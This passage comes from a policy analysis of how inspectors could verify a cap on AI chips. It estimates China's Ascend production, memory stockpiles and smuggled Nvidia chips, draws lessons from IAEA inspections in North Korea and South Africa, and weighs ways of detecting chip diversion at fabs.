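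TechInsights, a company that takes chips apart to see who made them, found parts from TSMC and from the South Korean memory makers Samsung and SK Hynix in Huawei's flagship chip, the 910C. The House Select Committee on China (2025) cited this teardown in a letter to the Commerce Secretary as evidence that the chip was not made in China. McGuire raises the possibility that TSMC made almost all of the 910B and 910C dies, and estimates by Patel and colleagues are consistent with this. The Ascend chips they count for 2024 and 2025 contain 2.0 to 2.2 million dies. Allowing for losses in packaging, Huawei would have needed 2.6 to 3.0 million, about as many as they think TSMC supplied.

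But SMIC was making dies too. Patel and colleagues expected it to produce enough in 2025 for a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs, or about 2.5 million dies. McGuire gives SemiAnalysis's figure as up to 1.5 million, possibly because he counted each 910C as one die. If most of the chips Huawei shipped contained TSMC dies, many of SMIC's dies would still have been in storage at the end of the year. A government that wanted to hide them could cite the teardown as proof that SMIC had produced very little.

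### Stored components and the opening count

Huawei had time to stock up on memory as well. Bloomberg reported in August 2024 that Washington was planning to restrict HBM sales to China, but the controls did not arrive until December. Industry sources told CSIS that Huawei had bought enough for at least a year of its planned production.

Epoch AI has estimated how much of this memory was left at the start of 2026. It assumes that 80 percent of China's 13 million foreign stacks, or 10.4 million, went to Huawei. It then subtracts the memory used to make 300,000 910Bs, with four stacks each, and 610,000 910Cs, with eight. Because a fifth of chips fail in packaging, making these processors took 7.6 million stacks. The remaining 2.8 million are enough for 280,000 finished 910Cs, or about 215,000 H100e.

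This remainder is sensitive to the assumptions because it is the difference between two large numbers. Huawei could make 410,000 more 910Cs if it had received 90 percent of the stacks, but only 150,000 more if it had received 70 percent. With CSIS's packaging yield of 75 percent instead of Epoch AI's 80 percent, the estimate falls from 280,000 to 215,000.

An agreement that began on 1 January 2026 and counted only finished chips would have recorded none of this. If China also had enough dies, it could have added 215,000 H100e to its stock without starting any wafers, so inspectors in the fabs would have noticed nothing. Even if a government packaged the stored parts openly, its declared output would be more than its fabs' production could account for, and inspectors might suspect a secret fab. The opening declaration therefore has to list loose dies and memory stacks as well as finished chips.

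It also has to list wafers that are still in the fab. JP Morgan estimates that SMIC takes about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a packaged Ascend chip, while TSMC takes about three months on similar processes, according to Tom's Hardware. In a steady production line, the number of unfinished chips equals the rate of output multiplied by the time each chip takes to make. A line that finishes 800,000 chips a year would therefore have about 530,000 in progress at SMIC's pace, compared with 200,000 at TSMC's.

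### Whether the spread equals the amount a state could hide

Despite the fourfold range in the estimates, China would have trouble declaring 200,000 chips for 2025 and hiding the other 600,000, because it would also have to account for the memory. At CSIS's packaging yield, 200,000 910Cs would have used 2.1 million memory stacks, leaving the government to explain what happened to most of the 10.4 million that Epoch AI thinks Huawei received.

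Memory gives a tighter limit. If Chinese companies had put all 13 million stacks into 910Cs, and a fifth of the chips had failed in packaging, they would have finished 1.3 million, or about one million H100e. Epoch AI counts about 575,000 H100e of chips that Huawei made from the stockpile by the end of 2025. So China could have made at most roughly 425,000 H100e from this memory beyond that count. About half of that would have come from Huawei's leftover stacks, and the rest from stacks that went to other Chinese companies, which may have used them in chips they would declare. The hidden amount would probably be well below the maximum, though smuggled memory or an undercount of the 13 million stacks would raise that maximum.

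American negotiators may also know more than the public does. The officials who told CSIS about the 2 million dies evidently had some count of their own, and intelligence agencies can intercept messages or recruit people inside a company. Official statements give mixed evidence on how good that knowledge is. Six months after Kessler's testimony, the White House decided to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 to China, taking into account estimates that 910C capacity would rise to "a few million" in 2026, according to a Bloomberg report quoted by the House Select Committee on China. The committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, doubted that China could make the chip at scale and asked the Commerce Department for a briefing on the evidence.

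Both official estimates suited the policies they supported. Kessler gave the lower one to lawmakers who feared that China was catching up despite the export controls, and the higher one helped justify relaxing those controls. If Washington had believed Kessler's number, it would have had no reason to question a Chinese declaration of 300,000 chips. A state can hide the most chips when its rival's private estimate is too low, and the spread of public estimates is little help in judging whether the private one is.

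The spread of estimates can also be too narrow. Few people outside China have inside knowledge of SMIC or Huawei, so analysts can easily share a mistake. In 2024, anyone who relied on the view that TSMC's contribution was small would have missed most of the same dies.

Estimates of a year's production tend to improve later, as investigators take chips apart and companies publish accounts. But production in later years may be harder to estimate because fewer of the parts come from abroad. Patel and colleagues describe a growing network of shell companies around Huawei and new fabs that might together outproduce SMIC. An industry specialist writing in American Affairs (2026) concedes that parts of China's technology landscape remain opaque.

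Analysts can also lose a source of data by publishing a finding. They suspected CoAsia and Faraday, the two Samsung distributors whose revenue had jumped, of supplying restricted HBM to China. Patel and colleagues believe they ended this trade by exposing it, since the distributors' revenue returned to normal, but they warn that memory could still be arriving by other routes. Analysts now have to find any such routes without the jump in revenue that revealed the first. The longer governments wait to agree on a cap, the more of the opening stock will date from years with poor foreign records.

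### Evidence that survives

Foreign suppliers' records are the hardest for a government to change. Their invoices can be useful even when the buyer lied about its identity. TSMC's books would have listed the dies that went to Huawei under another customer's name, but a national cap depends on how many dies reached China, not on which Chinese company ordered them. Records of sales through distributors are harder to use, because the manufacturer may not know where the goods ended up.

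The exporting and importing countries each record a shipment at customs, so inspectors can check a Chinese entry against a Taiwanese or South Korean one. But the usefulness of these records depends on how the goods were described. Patel and colleagues say that some of the smuggled HBM entered China attached to chips that didn't work. A customs officer might reasonably have recorded such a shipment as chips, and an inspector who later searched the records for memory would not have found it.

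Finished chips also provide evidence of past production, and a government cannot easily alter those that have left its control. Taking apart one chip shows who made its dies, and doing so for a random sample could help estimate the total number of dies used. Suppose inspectors examine 200 Ascend dies and find that TSMC made 60 percent of them. If Huawei has used all 2.9 million of its TSMC dies, it has used about 2.9 ÷ 0.6 = 4.8 million dies in total. Sampling error alone would give a 95 percent range of roughly 4.3 to 5.5 million. But inspectors can only sample the chips they can reach. If the government had hidden mainly chips with SMIC dies, TSMC's share of the sample would be too high and the estimated total too low.

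A similar calculation is possible with serial numbers, which Allied statisticians used to estimate German tank production in the Second World War. If a manufacturer numbers its chips consecutively from 1, and the highest number in a random sample of k chips is m, the best simple estimate of the total is m + m/k − 1. If the highest number in a sample of 50 were 760,000, the estimate would be about 775,000 chips. The method fails if the manufacturer skips numbers or uses several series, so inspectors would first have to learn how Huawei assigns serial numbers.

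Inside China, the machine logs at SMIC would be the most detailed record of past production, but SMIC holds them and could edit or delete them before inspectors arrived. Copies abroad are probably scarce, since American rules forbid US persons to service restricted equipment. Inspectors would also need the logs from neighbouring buildings. Patel and colleagues describe two SMIC fabs that are legally separate but operate as one, with an overhead track carrying wafers between them.

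Tax records and domestic invoices have the same weakness as the logs, but more people handle them. A company that deleted a million dies from its production records would also have to alter its tax returns and its records of sales and materials purchases, and its customers and suppliers would have to make matching changes. A government could order all of them to do so, but it would then depend on many people to keep quiet and make no mistakes, and an old backup or a forgotten delivery note could expose the falsification.

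Some of those people might talk to inspectors, and could explain confusing records or reveal that a second set exists. But most would know only about their own part of the process, and honest witnesses can disagree, as they may have over SMIC's yield. A government can also threaten its own citizens in a way it can't threaten Samsung's accountants. Testimony would be most useful as a guide to where inspectors should look.

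### American records

A Chinese inspector reconstructing American production would begin with much better public information. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company would make 4 to 5 million AI chips in 2025, double its 2024 output. Epoch AI estimates its 2025 sales at 4.5 million. Nvidia also has to report its revenue to shareholders and the US Securities and Exchange Commission, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC has its own record of the dies. The US government would need help from Nvidia, its auditors and TSMC to hide a large batch of past production.

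Company accounts are a poor substitute for a count of chips. According to CSIS, Nvidia's filings show $17 billion of revenue from Chinese customers in the financial year ending in January 2025. CSIS presumes that most of it came from H20 sales, but the filings don't list the chips sold. They assign revenue to countries by billing address, so they don't show where customers installed the chips or whether anyone later resold them.

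Google, Amazon and Microsoft also design AI chips, and a company that installs its own chips does not have to sell them, so there may be no revenue from which to estimate their number. That makes TSMC's production records more important. TSMC is expanding production in the United States, where Washington would have more influence over the factory's records than it has in Taiwan. Huawei's orders through an intermediary show that TSMC's customer list can be misleading. An American agency could in principle do the same, although the wafers would still appear in TSMC's total.

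## Recorded cases of concealment: nuclear declarations and smuggled chips

No government has declared its AI chips to inspectors, so evidence on how such a check might go has to come from other cases. In the early 1990s, North Korea and South Africa each gave the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear plants around the world, a list of nuclear material they had already made. The agency had not watched them make it, so its inspectors had to infer past production from samples and records, as chip inspectors would for chips made before a compute cap. The smuggling of Nvidia chips into China offers more direct evidence of how many AI chips can move before outsiders notice.

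### North Korea's plutonium

North Korea filed its initial report with the IAEA on 4 May 1992. The report listed a small experimental reactor and a nearly finished "Radiochemical Laboratory", which was in fact a plant for separating plutonium from used reactor fuel. The North Koreans showed inspectors less than 100 grams of plutonium, according to *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA* (Fischer 1997), an excerpt from Fischer's history of the agency. They said they had separated it from damaged fuel rods in a single operation in 1990 and had made no more apart from a few grams in a 1970s experiment.

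Inspectors could test this account by comparing samples of the separated plutonium and the waste. Plutonium is a mixture of isotopes, atoms of the same element with different masses, and the proportions depend on how long the fuel was in the reactor. Separation leaves a little plutonium in the liquid waste, so the product and waste from one operation should have the same proportions.

The IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) dates the first inconsistencies between North Korea's declaration and the samples to July 1992. The waste indicated plutonium that North Korea had not declared, and the declared plutonium indicated waste that inspectors had not seen. Neither fitted the stated history of the fuel, and the analyses suggested several operations instead of one. In a briefing to the UN Security Council published by the IAEA (1993), Hans Blix,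 the agency's director general, compared the plutonium and the waste to two gloves that don't match.

But the samples could not show how much plutonium was missing. Blix told the Council that it might be grams or kilograms. By Fischer's figures, 40 to 50 kilograms is enough for five to ten warheads, so the inspectors could not tell whether North Korea had hidden a laboratory sample or enough plutonium for a bomb.

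To find out, the agency needed the rest of the waste. A few kilograms of plutonium are no bigger than a fist, but separating each kilogram leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste. American satellite images showed two likely storage sites. Agency officials had already visited one and seen a one-storey building containing military equipment, but pictures taken during construction showed a lower floor that landscaping now hid. At the other, workers had covered the ground with earth, erased the road and planted trees.

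North Korea refused to let inspectors take samples at either site, saying that both were military and objecting to the IAEA's use of third-party information. In February 1993 the agency formally demanded a special inspection, and in March North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 1994 it unloaded the reactor's fuel so hastily that, according to Fischer, inspectors had almost no chance of reconstructing the fuel's history. The United States then negotiated a freeze on further production, which postponed access to the waste sites by at least five years. At the end of 1995 the IAEA still could not verify the initial report.

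The inspectors found strong evidence within three months that the declaration was false, but in more than three years they could not establish how far off it was. Inspectors checking a compute cap could easily end up in the same position. They might learn from memory deliveries that a government had declared too few chips, but the government could then refuse the visit they would need to find out whether it had hidden 10,000 or 300,000.

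Fischer concludes that the United States decided it could accept uncertainty about past plutonium production but could not accept continued production. Parties to a compute cap might make the same choice. That choice would fit the AI Futures Project's plan better than it would fit the stricter draft by Scher and colleagues.

### South Africa's uranium

South Africa's declaration appears to have been accurate, but inspectors took years to confirm it. The country had built six nuclear bombs and part of a seventh, then dismantled them before it signed an inspection agreement in September 1991. Its initial report listed the highly enriched uranium (HEU) from the bombs but, according to the Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*, did not mention the weapons. The inspectors had to establish whether South Africa had made any HEU it had not listed.

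The HEU came from a pilot enrichment plant that had produced it between 1978 and 1989. Such a plant takes in natural uranium, of which about 0.7 percent is the isotope uranium-235, and divides it into a small enriched stream and a large depleted one. The uranium-235 has to balance:

uranium-235 in feed = uranium-235 in enriched product + uranium-235 in depleted uranium + losses

The inspectors did this calculation from the plant's accounts and found an "apparent discrepancy", according to the IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992). One likely cause was poor measurement. The plant had measured its enriched uranium to the standards of the time, but it had no formal programme for checking measurements of depleted uranium, which the managers considered nearly worthless.

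Suppose a plant took in 100 tonnes of natural uranium containing 710 kilograms of uranium-235, and made 300 kilograms of highly enriched uranium (HEU) containing 270 kilograms of uranium-235. The other 440 kilograms would remain in 99.7 tonnes of depleted uranium, at a concentration of 0.44 percent. If measurements of that concentration were 0.02 percentage points too low, about 20 kilograms of uranium-235 would seem to be missing, or 7 percent of the amount in the HEU, even though nobody had taken any.

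Scrap dies could cause the same problem at a chip factory, since operators who never expected an inspection may have kept poor records of what they threw away.

The inspectors in South Africa also tried to work out how much HEU the plant could have produced. The government first offered the plant's operating records. When the inspectors said these were not enough, it added the accounts, the electricity consumption since 1980 and the history of uranium imports and transfers. Many of the files went back to the mid-1970s, although inspection agreements require states to keep records for only five years. The inspectors checked the archive at random and looked closely at periods when production had fluctuated. They compared the declared output with the electricity used, the uranium fed in and the times when each part of the plant was running, and found that the figures agreed.

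By September 1993 the inspectors had made four more visits and examined many thousands of records. Technical reports from the plant described unusual chemical losses that had reduced its output. The IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) reports that this work had substantially reduced the discrepancy, and that it was reasonable to conclude that the declared HEU matched what the plant could have made. Neither of the agency's reports gives the discrepancy in kilograms, so outsiders cannot tell how much HEU could have gone uncounted. A second plant, which made low-enriched uranium, still had an unexplained discrepancy.

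Kelley (2023), in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*, estimates that checking the uranium accounts took hundreds of person-days. He was the American weapons engineer on the inspection team, and he says the government granted every request for a visit. Even so, the agency did not finish verifying the initial report until 1995. Only in 2010 did it issue its broader conclusion that all the country's nuclear material was in peaceful use or otherwise accounted for.

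South Africa did withhold the names of some foreign uranium suppliers, along with the shipping documents. Inspectors also agreed not to investigate foreign help for the weapons programme because, according to Kelley, disclosures could have led to prosecutions for breaking sanctions. China would have a similar reason to protect the companies that sold Huawei restricted memory. If it did, inspectors would lose some of their best evidence.

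The South African government had destroyed most of its classified weapons documents by 23 March 1993, the day before it revealed the programme. Inspectors could still trace the HEU from the bombs back into the uranium accounts, but nobody had recorded how much natural and depleted uranium the weapons programme used. Kelley's first lesson from these inspections is that nobody should destroy evidence before analysing it thoroughly. The IAEA did not always preserve its own evidence. In the late 1990s it lost its files on the day-to-day work in South Africa, and when some of them turned up in 2008, someone shredded them.

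The team had also come close to confirming the quantities of uranium without learning what it was for. In 1992 it visited Vastrap, an air force target range in the Kalahari Desert, took samples and found no evidence of nuclear testing. The next year South Africa revealed that it had dug two shafts there for a nuclear test and then abandoned the site. Inspectors would need to know what chips were for to enforce a limit on their use, though not to enforce a limit on their number.

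### How chips differ from nuclear material

Both countries had finished making the material before inspectors arrived, and both wrote and kept the main records. The same would be true of chips made before a compute cap, but the physical evidence would be much weaker. A plutonium sample can contradict a state's account of a whole operation, whereas an Ascend chip shows who made it and roughly when, but not how many others the factory made. A fab can also crush its rejected dies, leaving far less behind than 200 cubic metres of radioactive waste.

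Chips are easier to count than uranium once inspectors have found them. Some uranium is always inside an enrichment plant's equipment, and South African managers had been unwilling to stop production to drain it for a stock-take. A data centre contains whole chips with serial numbers, so if 500 are missing, the cause is a clerical mistake or somebody moving them, not measurement error. The difficulty is finding the chips. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* contrasts chipmaking machines, which are heavy and hard to transport, with chips, which are small, easy to conceal and made by the millions.

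Hidden chips also lose value much faster than hidden plutonium. Plutonium from 1990 could still go into a bomb, but Epoch AI counts 400 of Nvidia's A100 chips, launched in 2020, as equivalent to only 126 H100s. A fixed undeclared stock becomes less important as the declared chips improve. It could still matter if the state uses it in the first few years, while inspectors are still going through the archives. If a cap slows the production of better chips, old ones will also stay useful for longer.

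### How many chips smugglers brought into China

Estimates of chip smuggling have risen quickly and remain very uncertain. In October 2023, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2023) guessed that hundreds of controlled AI chips, or plausibly the low thousands, would be smuggled into China that year. Its estimate for 2024, made after the year had ended, ranged from 10,000 to several hundred thousand (CNAS 2025). The first guess may still have been right, since smuggling grew after the United States tightened its controls in late 2023.

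Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100 equivalents (H100e) were smuggled into China through 2025, about a third of the country's computing power. It combines two estimates of the same smuggled chips, one based on diversion from legitimate supply chains and the other on dealers' sales inside China. The ranges below are 90 percent intervals, except CNAS's.

| Estimate | Period | Median | Range |
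|---|---|---:|---:|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 chips | 66,000–440,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 280,000 chips | 110,000–751,000 |
| Epoch AI, from diversion | Through 2025 | 530,000 H100e | 180,000–1.6 million |
| Epoch AI, from resale | Through 2025 | 700,000 H100e | 230,000–2.3 million |
| Epoch AI, combined | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100e | 290,000–1.6 million |

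The diversion estimate starts with cases alleged by prosecutors and journalists, which add up to about 282,000 H100e. Two cases account for nearly 90 percent of this. Prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips, which Epoch AI counts as 141,000 H100e. Journalists have raised questions about another 111,000 H100e imported by Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore.

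Epoch AI then adjusts for chips that never reached China, inaccurate reports and undetected smuggling. It assumes that at least half of the Supermicro chips arrived, and anywhere from none to all of Megaspeed's missing ones. Using middle values for both reduces the estimate from 282,000 H100e to about 190,000. If the reports are 80 percent accurate, the estimate falls to about 152,000. If investigators have also detected a quarter of all diversion, the true total is about 610,000. Epoch AI's full simulation, which draws each value from a range, has a lower median of 530,000.

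Most of the uncertainty comes from the detection rate. In the simplified calculation, a rate of 10 percent would imply 1.5 million H100e, and a rate of 80 percent would imply 190,000. Epoch AI uses that range in its main text, though a note to the report gives 60 percent as the upper end. Epoch AI based its central value partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may be a poor guide to chip smuggling.

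Epoch AI estimates resale by multiplying the number of dealers by the number of chips each one sells. In 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported more than 70 distributors, and the New York Times found a similar number. Epoch AI assumes there were between 38 and 150 dealers that year, each selling 204 to 12,000 chips, and thinks that about 82 percent of smuggled chips pass through such dealers. Values near the middle of both ranges on a logarithmic scale are 75 dealers and 1,600 chips per dealer, which give 120,000 chips. Dividing by 0.82 to include chips smuggled in other ways gives a total of about 146,000, close to CNAS's median.

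That agreement exists partly because Epoch AI took its dealer numbers for 2024 from CNAS. ChinaTalk's estimate, a median of 452,000 H100e through 2025, also starts from CNAS's work. Epoch AI's two estimates aren't fully independent of each other either, since some of the same cases appear in both. Averaging them produces a narrower range than either has alone, which may make the combined figure look more certain than it is.

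### The traces that smugglers left

Much of this trade escaped notice at the time. According to The Wire China, a company called Hao Global bought 60 circuit boards from Lenovo in October 2024, each with room for up to eight H100s. Lenovo's compliance team heard that the chips were for an American user, but the buyer was in Shenzhen. A courier collected the order in North Carolina the next month and flew it from New York to Singapore and then Hong Kong. Investigators later reconstructed the route from sale and shipping records. Epoch AI, citing a plea deal in the case, reports that a total of 1,776 H100s are believed to have reached China.

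Prosecutors in Florida say a fake property company served as a front for sending 400 A100s to China through Thailand and Malaysia (Fortune, 2026). These smugglers also had to buy from a legitimate seller and use ordinary freight routes, which left records in several countries.

Public trade data reveal much less smuggling. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million, roughly half a percent of the value of the alleged Supermicro diversion. C4ADS counted only chips named explicitly in documents, and says its findings almost certainly understate the flow. The data are useful for finding routes and companies, but would be a poor basis for estimating the total.

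C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026) identified at least 56 restricted chips in contracts that Chinese universities and research institutes signed between July 2025 and January 2026. The chips were often hidden in large orders covering many products. One state telecommunications institute awarded a contract for four A100s to a supplier that was not an authorised Nvidia distributor. These buyers apparently felt little need for secrecy. Selling export-controlled chips is legal inside China, so dealers can advertise them openly.

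A comparison similar to a material balance revealed that some of Megaspeed's chips were unaccounted for. The company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia's catalogue of the equipment at Megaspeed's sites covered only about 86,000. The comparison did not show where the other roughly 50,000 had gone, so Epoch AI allows for the possibility that none reached China.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, repeatedly said in 2025 that there was no evidence of diversion. According to Quartz, he argued that the servers weighed nearly two tons and were easy to track, but Under Secretary Kessler contradicted him. CyberScoop reported in April 2026 that prosecutors had charged six men in three weeks with smuggling billions of dollars' worth of chips. Governments may know of a scheme before the public does. Epoch AI notes that the Commerce Department had put a hold on the suspicious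 Supermicro shipments long before the indictment became public.

### What smuggling shows about domestic chips

A government that diverted its own chips could avoid most of these traces, because it would not have to deceive a foreign seller, send anything through customs or look for buyers online. It could order a packaging plant to load finished chips onto military trucks and leave them out of the accounts. Foreigners who had only court cases and trade data would probably detect a smaller share of these chips than of smuggled ones.

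Inspectors under a compute cap would also search much harder than American export officials, who have to pick out a few illegal shipments from a vast legal trade. The inspectors could concentrate on a small number of fabs and packaging plants, and intelligence agencies could help them, as they did in North Korea. In Iraq, Kelley writes, the United States knew about an undeclared uranium plant at Al Qaim before the IAEA did. The smuggling record provides little evidence of how well a state could hide chips from this kind of search or use its own security services to prevent leaks. CNAS thought in 2023 that independent entrepreneurs were behind most chip smuggling.

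A smuggling trade run by many entrepreneurs is hard to measure because catching one of them may reveal nothing about the others. A state programme might be harder to discover but easier to reconstruct afterwards, since one senior defector or one set of delivery records could expose all of it. Epoch AI similarly argues that catching a repeat smuggler can reveal their earlier shipments.

Most of the evidence about the Supermicro and Hao Global smuggling cases comes from American courts and journalists. That openness would also help Chinese inspectors in America. The Chinese government could keep such a case out of its courts and newspapers much more easily than the American government could.

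Smuggling also makes the opening count less certain. The low and high ends of Epoch AI's estimate of smuggled chips are 1.3 million H100e apart, about three times the roughly 425,000 H100e that China could have made from its foreign memory stockpile in addition to the known Huawei chips. A government that wanted an undeclared stock on the first day of a cap might therefore prefer to leave smuggled Nvidia chips out of its declaration, but it would first have to collect them from the companies and universities that use them.

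The Chinese government may not know how many smuggled chips there are either, so even an honest declaration could be wrong by hundreds of thousands of H100e. Blix told the Security Council that mistakes in initial reports were common and that closer investigation normally cleared them up. China could plausibly blame poor information for an error in its count of smuggled chips, but less plausibly for an error in its count of chips made at home, because Huawei and a few other companies design most of those and the government can demand their records.

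## Diverting new chips while factories are inspected

Once an agreement is in force, inspectors can count new chips at the fab instead of relying on old records. Scher and Thiergart (2024) say in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that fewer than 20 facilities fabricate cutting-edge AI chips, and they expect new chips to be easier to track than existing ones. To divert new chips, a state would have to take them from a fab under inspection or run a secret one.

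### Counting at a declared fab

The invented country from the earlier calculations finishes 120,000 AI wafers a year. Fabs usually carry wafers in boxes of 25, so about 13 boxes of AI wafers would leave each day, and a camera at the exit could easily count them. Telling them from other wafers is harder, because a company making 45,000 advanced wafers a month, as Patel and colleagues expected of SMIC, would send out about 60 boxes a day, many holding processors for phones or laptops.

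A photograph of each wafer would usually be enough to tell AI chips from phone processors. Allowing for partial dies lost at the edge, a wafer has room for about 460 phone processors of 137 square millimetres, but only about 80 of the large Ascend dies. The photograph would not need to be sharp enough to show the circuits. Inspectors might still need to test a sample, since some chips for ordinary servers are also large.

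The count misses any wafer that leaves by another route, so inspectors need to know the building's layout as well as the production process. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) describes how inspectors check declared accounts of nuclear material by taking on-site measurements, using surveillance and verifying each facility's layout. Layout would matter just as much at the two SMIC fabs joined by an overhead track, because a camera at one building's exit would not record wafers that left through the other.

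The government could also divert working dies by recording them as scrap. Suppose it does this with 5 percent of them. An estimate of output from factory records would probably not reveal the diversion, because in the earlier example such an estimate was uncertain by about 6 percent even with full access. Inspectors would have to account for individual dies instead.

Of the 9.6 million dies on the year's wafers, 5.76 million fail. If the government diverts 192,000 working dies and records them as failures, its books will show 5,952,000 failures, but the scrap store will be about 3 percent short. Inspectors could find the gap by counting the scrap. If the government replaced the missing dies with blanks, a random sample of 100 pieces would include at least one blank 96 percent of the time.

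This only works if the fab keeps its rejected dies until inspectors have checked them. Storing them would be easy, because a standard wafer is less than a millimetre thick and a whole year's scrap comes to about 3 cubic metres of silicon. But the small volume also makes theft easier. The 192,000 diverted dies would take up about 100 litres, roughly the capacity of a large suitcase, and would be enough for 72,000 finished chips, or about 55,000 H100e.

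Inspectors would have to retest some of the rejected dies to check whether they really failed, since a count can't show this. They would need the manufacturer's test program or one of their own. They would also have to watch the scrap being destroyed afterwards, or working dies could leave the store later.

A country could also hide working chips by reporting them as packaging failures. The invented country starts packaging 1.92 million chips and loses 480,000. If it reported another 72,000 good chips as failures, its packaging yield would appear to fall from 75 percent to about 71 percent, which inspectors would find hard to reject from records alone. But failed packages are physical objects containing dies and memory stacks, so inspectors could ask to see the extra 72,000.

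Inspectors would rely on chain of custody between the fab and the packaging plant. A government could order both companies to leave the same box out of their records, but inspectors at both sites and seals on the boxes in transit would make that much harder.

After the final test, each chip's serial number would go into a register. A manufacturer can also store in the chip which wafer its die came from and the die's position on that wafer. If inspectors found a chip at an undeclared site, they could check whether the fab had listed that die as scrap. A single chip falsely listed as scrap could discredit a whole batch of test records, but inspectors would first have to find it.

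Last, inspectors have to confirm that the chips reached a declared data centre. Scher and Thiergart would have them check for a random sample of the chips on the register. If 5 percent were missing, a sample of 60 would include at least one missing chip 95 percent of the time. If only 0.5 percent were missing, the sample would have to be about 600. Inspectors could manage either sample for a stock of a million chips. But a sample drawn from the register can never include a chip that the manufacturer left off it, so the check also depends on an honest count at the fab and packaging plant.

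Chips could also report their own locations. A server sends a signal to the chip and times the reply. Since light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, a reply after two milliseconds means the chip is no more than 300 kilometres away. This would expose a chip shipped across an ocean, but it could hardly distinguish a declared building from an undeclared one in the same city. The method also depends on a secret key inside each chip. If someone extracted the key, another device could impersonate the chip. CNAS (2026) recommends location verification and stronger controls on high-bandwidth memory to keep scarce chips from reaching unauthorised users. A state diverting its own chips could leave out the location function, so the memory controls would probably hinder it more.

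### How ready the checks are

Scher and Thiergart rate the technical feasibility of many measures and estimate how long each would take to prepare. Those listed below would help inspectors follow chips after production or look for undeclared fabs.

| Measure | Feasibility | Preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Register of chip owners and locations | High | Under 1 year |
| Counting and identifying chips in data centres | High | Under 1 year |
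| Joint monitoring of data-centre perimeters and gates | High | Under 2 years |
| Tamper-evident chips or packaging | High | 1–5 years |
| Location checks by timed signals | High | 2–4 years |
| Satellite images of construction | High | Under 1 year |
| Tracking specialist staff | High | Under 1 year |

The paper describes these estimates as rough and bases them on earlier research and discussions with experts. It also assumes that governments strongly want an agreement. "High" therefore means that the measure is technically feasible. It is weak evidence about whether SMIC or Intel would admit inspectors. For the fabs, the paper proposes a register of production sites, resident inspectors, cameras, employee interviews and inventory audits. The inspectors would check that a plant has its declared capacity and that nobody is making or distributing chips without authorisation.

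The later draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would turn much of this into treaty obligations. Its coalition would track new chips, control exports of chipmaking equipment and carry out challenge inspections, which are visits to sites under suspicion. The two works agree on how to track chips, but they share a lead author, so the second isn't independent support for the first.

Baker and colleagues focus more on what chips do in data centres. Of their six layers, the three that depend on people (whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence) would be the most useful against diversion at a fab. A packaging engineer might know about undeclared chips, which sensors attached to declared chips can't reveal. Baker and colleagues consider these three layers the closest to ready, but their effectiveness is unclear because it depends on how many people know about the violation, how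 loyal those people are and how well they lie. The findings come from a literature review, 18 expert interviews and the researchers' own analysis.

Plan A is more confident that new chips can be controlled. In Astral Codex Ten's account, the two governments tell chip designers and factories to supply only licensed customers, and auditors from both countries check that new chips go to monitored data centres. The account calls control of the chip supply "easy" because few companies are involved and all of them answer to Washington, Beijing or close partners. That is a good reason to expect companies to obey their governments, but it is much less reassuring if the government itself orders the diversion.

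The monitoring technology for Plan A's data centres would take another one or two years to prepare. IFP, an American think tank, still lists a fully verifiable data centre and government research programmes on verification among its recommendations. Baker and colleagues also say that many of the technologies they discuss have not yet been built or stress-tested. The case for catching a 5 percent diversion therefore rests on arithmetic and comparisons with other industries, rather than on a trial in which one team hid dies and another tried to find them. Such a trial would be fairly cheap, and a fab could run one without admitting foreigners.

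### A fab that inspectors do not know about

None of the counts above would include wafers from an undeclared fab. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) lists among the main difficulties of AI verification that negative claims are harder to prove than positive ones. A government can show what a factory makes by opening it to inspectors, but it has no comparable way to show that no other factory exists.

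Outsiders would have to look for the things a fab needs. Foreign suppliers can see some of these much better than others.

| What the fab needs | What outsiders could notice | Why they might miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | Sales and servicing by foreign makers | Machines can move between sites, and the state may build its own |
| Etching, deposition and inspection machines | Sales by American and other foreign makers | Declared fabs buy the same machines |
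| Clean rooms and power | Construction in satellite images | The building may resemble other industry or already exist |
| Specialist staff | Engineers leaving known employers | Some already work on state projects |
| Chemicals | Orders from foreign sole suppliers | Stockpiles and orders by declared fabs |
| High-bandwidth memory | Deliveries from foreign makers | Domestic memory, or chips that use another kind |

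Tracking of chipmaking equipment usually starts with lithography machines, because few companies make them. The most advanced ones use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. According to the American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), export controls have kept EUV machines out of China, but SMIC and Huawei are acquiring and repurposing older immersion machines, which print through a thin layer of water. Scher and Thiergart think tracking critical components such as EUV machines could prevent covert chip production for years. In China, inspectors would have to track the older machines too.

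They would also have to track the machines one by one. If an immersion machine prints 200 wafers an hour, runs 70 percent of the time, and has to print each wafer 35 times during production, it could handle about 2,900 wafers a month. That is more than the 2,500 a month that gave the invented country 360,000 extra chips a year, or about 280,000 H100e. The figures are illustrative, and a real fab would want a spare machine as well as many other kinds of equipment. Still, an error of one or two lithography machines in the sales records could hide five times as much computing power as the 5 percent diversion.

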